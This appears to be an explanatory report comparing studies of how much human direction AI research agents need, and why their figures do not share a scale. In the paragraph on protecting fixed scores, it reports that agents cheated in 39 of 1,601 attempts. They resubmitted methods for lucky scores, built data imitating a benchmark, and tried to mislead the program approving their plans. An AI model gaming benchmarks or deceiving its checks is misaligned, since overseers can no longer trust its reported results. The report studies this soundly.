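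The hint gain from a human research idea was about zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers for this kind of work. The result supports this only narrowly, because some of the ideas may have been poor hints. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. Each attempt also took about half an hour, so an agent could soon discover that its starting point was bad and abandon it.

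Agents given no human idea still had access to human research, since both groups read the same survey of published methods. In a separate test on sycophancy, removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the result suggests that the agents relied on earlier human research even when nobody gave them a direction. Also on sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family, which built on a published technique.

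The contrast between this experiment and the shadow evaluations is clearest when the work is divided into parts.

| Part of the research | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Original authors | Experimenters |
| Designing the study | Agent | Agent designs the method, experimenters the test |
| Implementing it | Agent, after one bug fix | Agent |
| Judging the result | Agent with AI reviewers, then the original authors | Program with fixed benchmarks |
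| Writing it up | Agent, with one request for clearer prose | Agent |

In both experiments, a person chose the question and an agent did the implementation. The largest difference was that agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide whether an experiment was convincing, while Chen and colleagues' agents received a benchmark score every time. People also directed the work by choosing those benchmarks, checking them and keeping one hidden, but they did this before the runs, so a count of interventions would not include it.

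The tasks differ in other ways, so the fixed score can't be the only reason for the different outcomes. Finding a training method that lowers a known error rate may simply be easier than producing a new result that satisfies expert reviewers. Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. Two of the three also have positions at Anthropic, whose model did the work.

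A fixed score also needs protection against cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data to imitate a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved its plans. None of these methods was reported as the result for any behaviour. People again created the rules and monitors that caught the cheating, although a model did the monitoring.

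### Why these figures don't share a scale

These results can't be combined into a single estimate of how much direction research agents needed in 2026, because each measures something different. OpenAI counts successful tasks with at least one intervention, Anthropic reports the share of work at a given level, Kirgis and colleagues report the grade of a paper, and Chen and colleagues compare scores with and without a human idea.

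These measures can give very different results for the same agent. Suppose a laboratory has 90 tasks that take a person one hour each and 10 that take nine hours each. An agent leads 45 of the short tasks and none of the long ones, so it leads 45% of the tasks but only 25% of the work measured in hours (45 of 180). If researchers corrected the agent once in 30 of those 45 tasks, an intervention count would record human help in two thirds of them. Someone could accurately describe this agent as leading nearly half of the research, leading a quarter of it, or needing help in most of the tasks it leads.

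The choice of tasks matters as much as the unit. Researchers at a company give an agent tasks they expect it to do well, or at least tasks worth explaining, so success rates describe only those tasks. OpenAI also excludes uncertain outcomes, which probably removes many open-ended questions because they are the hardest to mark as solved. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose questions without a simple test of success. It is unknown how often AI companies face such questions, and Kirgis and colleagues say that frontier development may depend less on them than on improving well-specified scores.

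The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were also more lenient than the experts, mostly returning a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. If AI raters are similarly lenient elsewhere, success rates based on their judgments will be too high. According to gentic.news, the June report put Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks at 76% in May 2026. Kirgis and colleagues note that a language model did the judging there as well. Although that figure and the two rejected papers both concern "open-ended" work, the results can't be compared until the same judge has assessed both.

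Companies' self-reported figures cover actual research on a scale that no outsider can match, but the companies decide what to count and when to publish, and outsiders can't inspect the records. Independent evaluators publish more of their evidence, but they can afford only a few long projects and don't always get access to the strongest models. The gap between the two kinds of figures therefore doesn't measure how much the companies exaggerate.

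To measure on a common scale how much direction agents need, evaluators would have to run the same agent on the same projects with several fixed amounts of direction, for example none, one comment a day, and a researcher on call throughout. Judges who didn't know how much direction the agent had received would then grade the results, and the evaluators would report the researcher's hours alongside the grades. Chen and colleagues' comparison comes closest, with 30 runs on each side, but it varies only the starting idea and uses tasks with a fixed score. No such comparison seems to exist yet for open-ended questions like those in the shadow evaluations.
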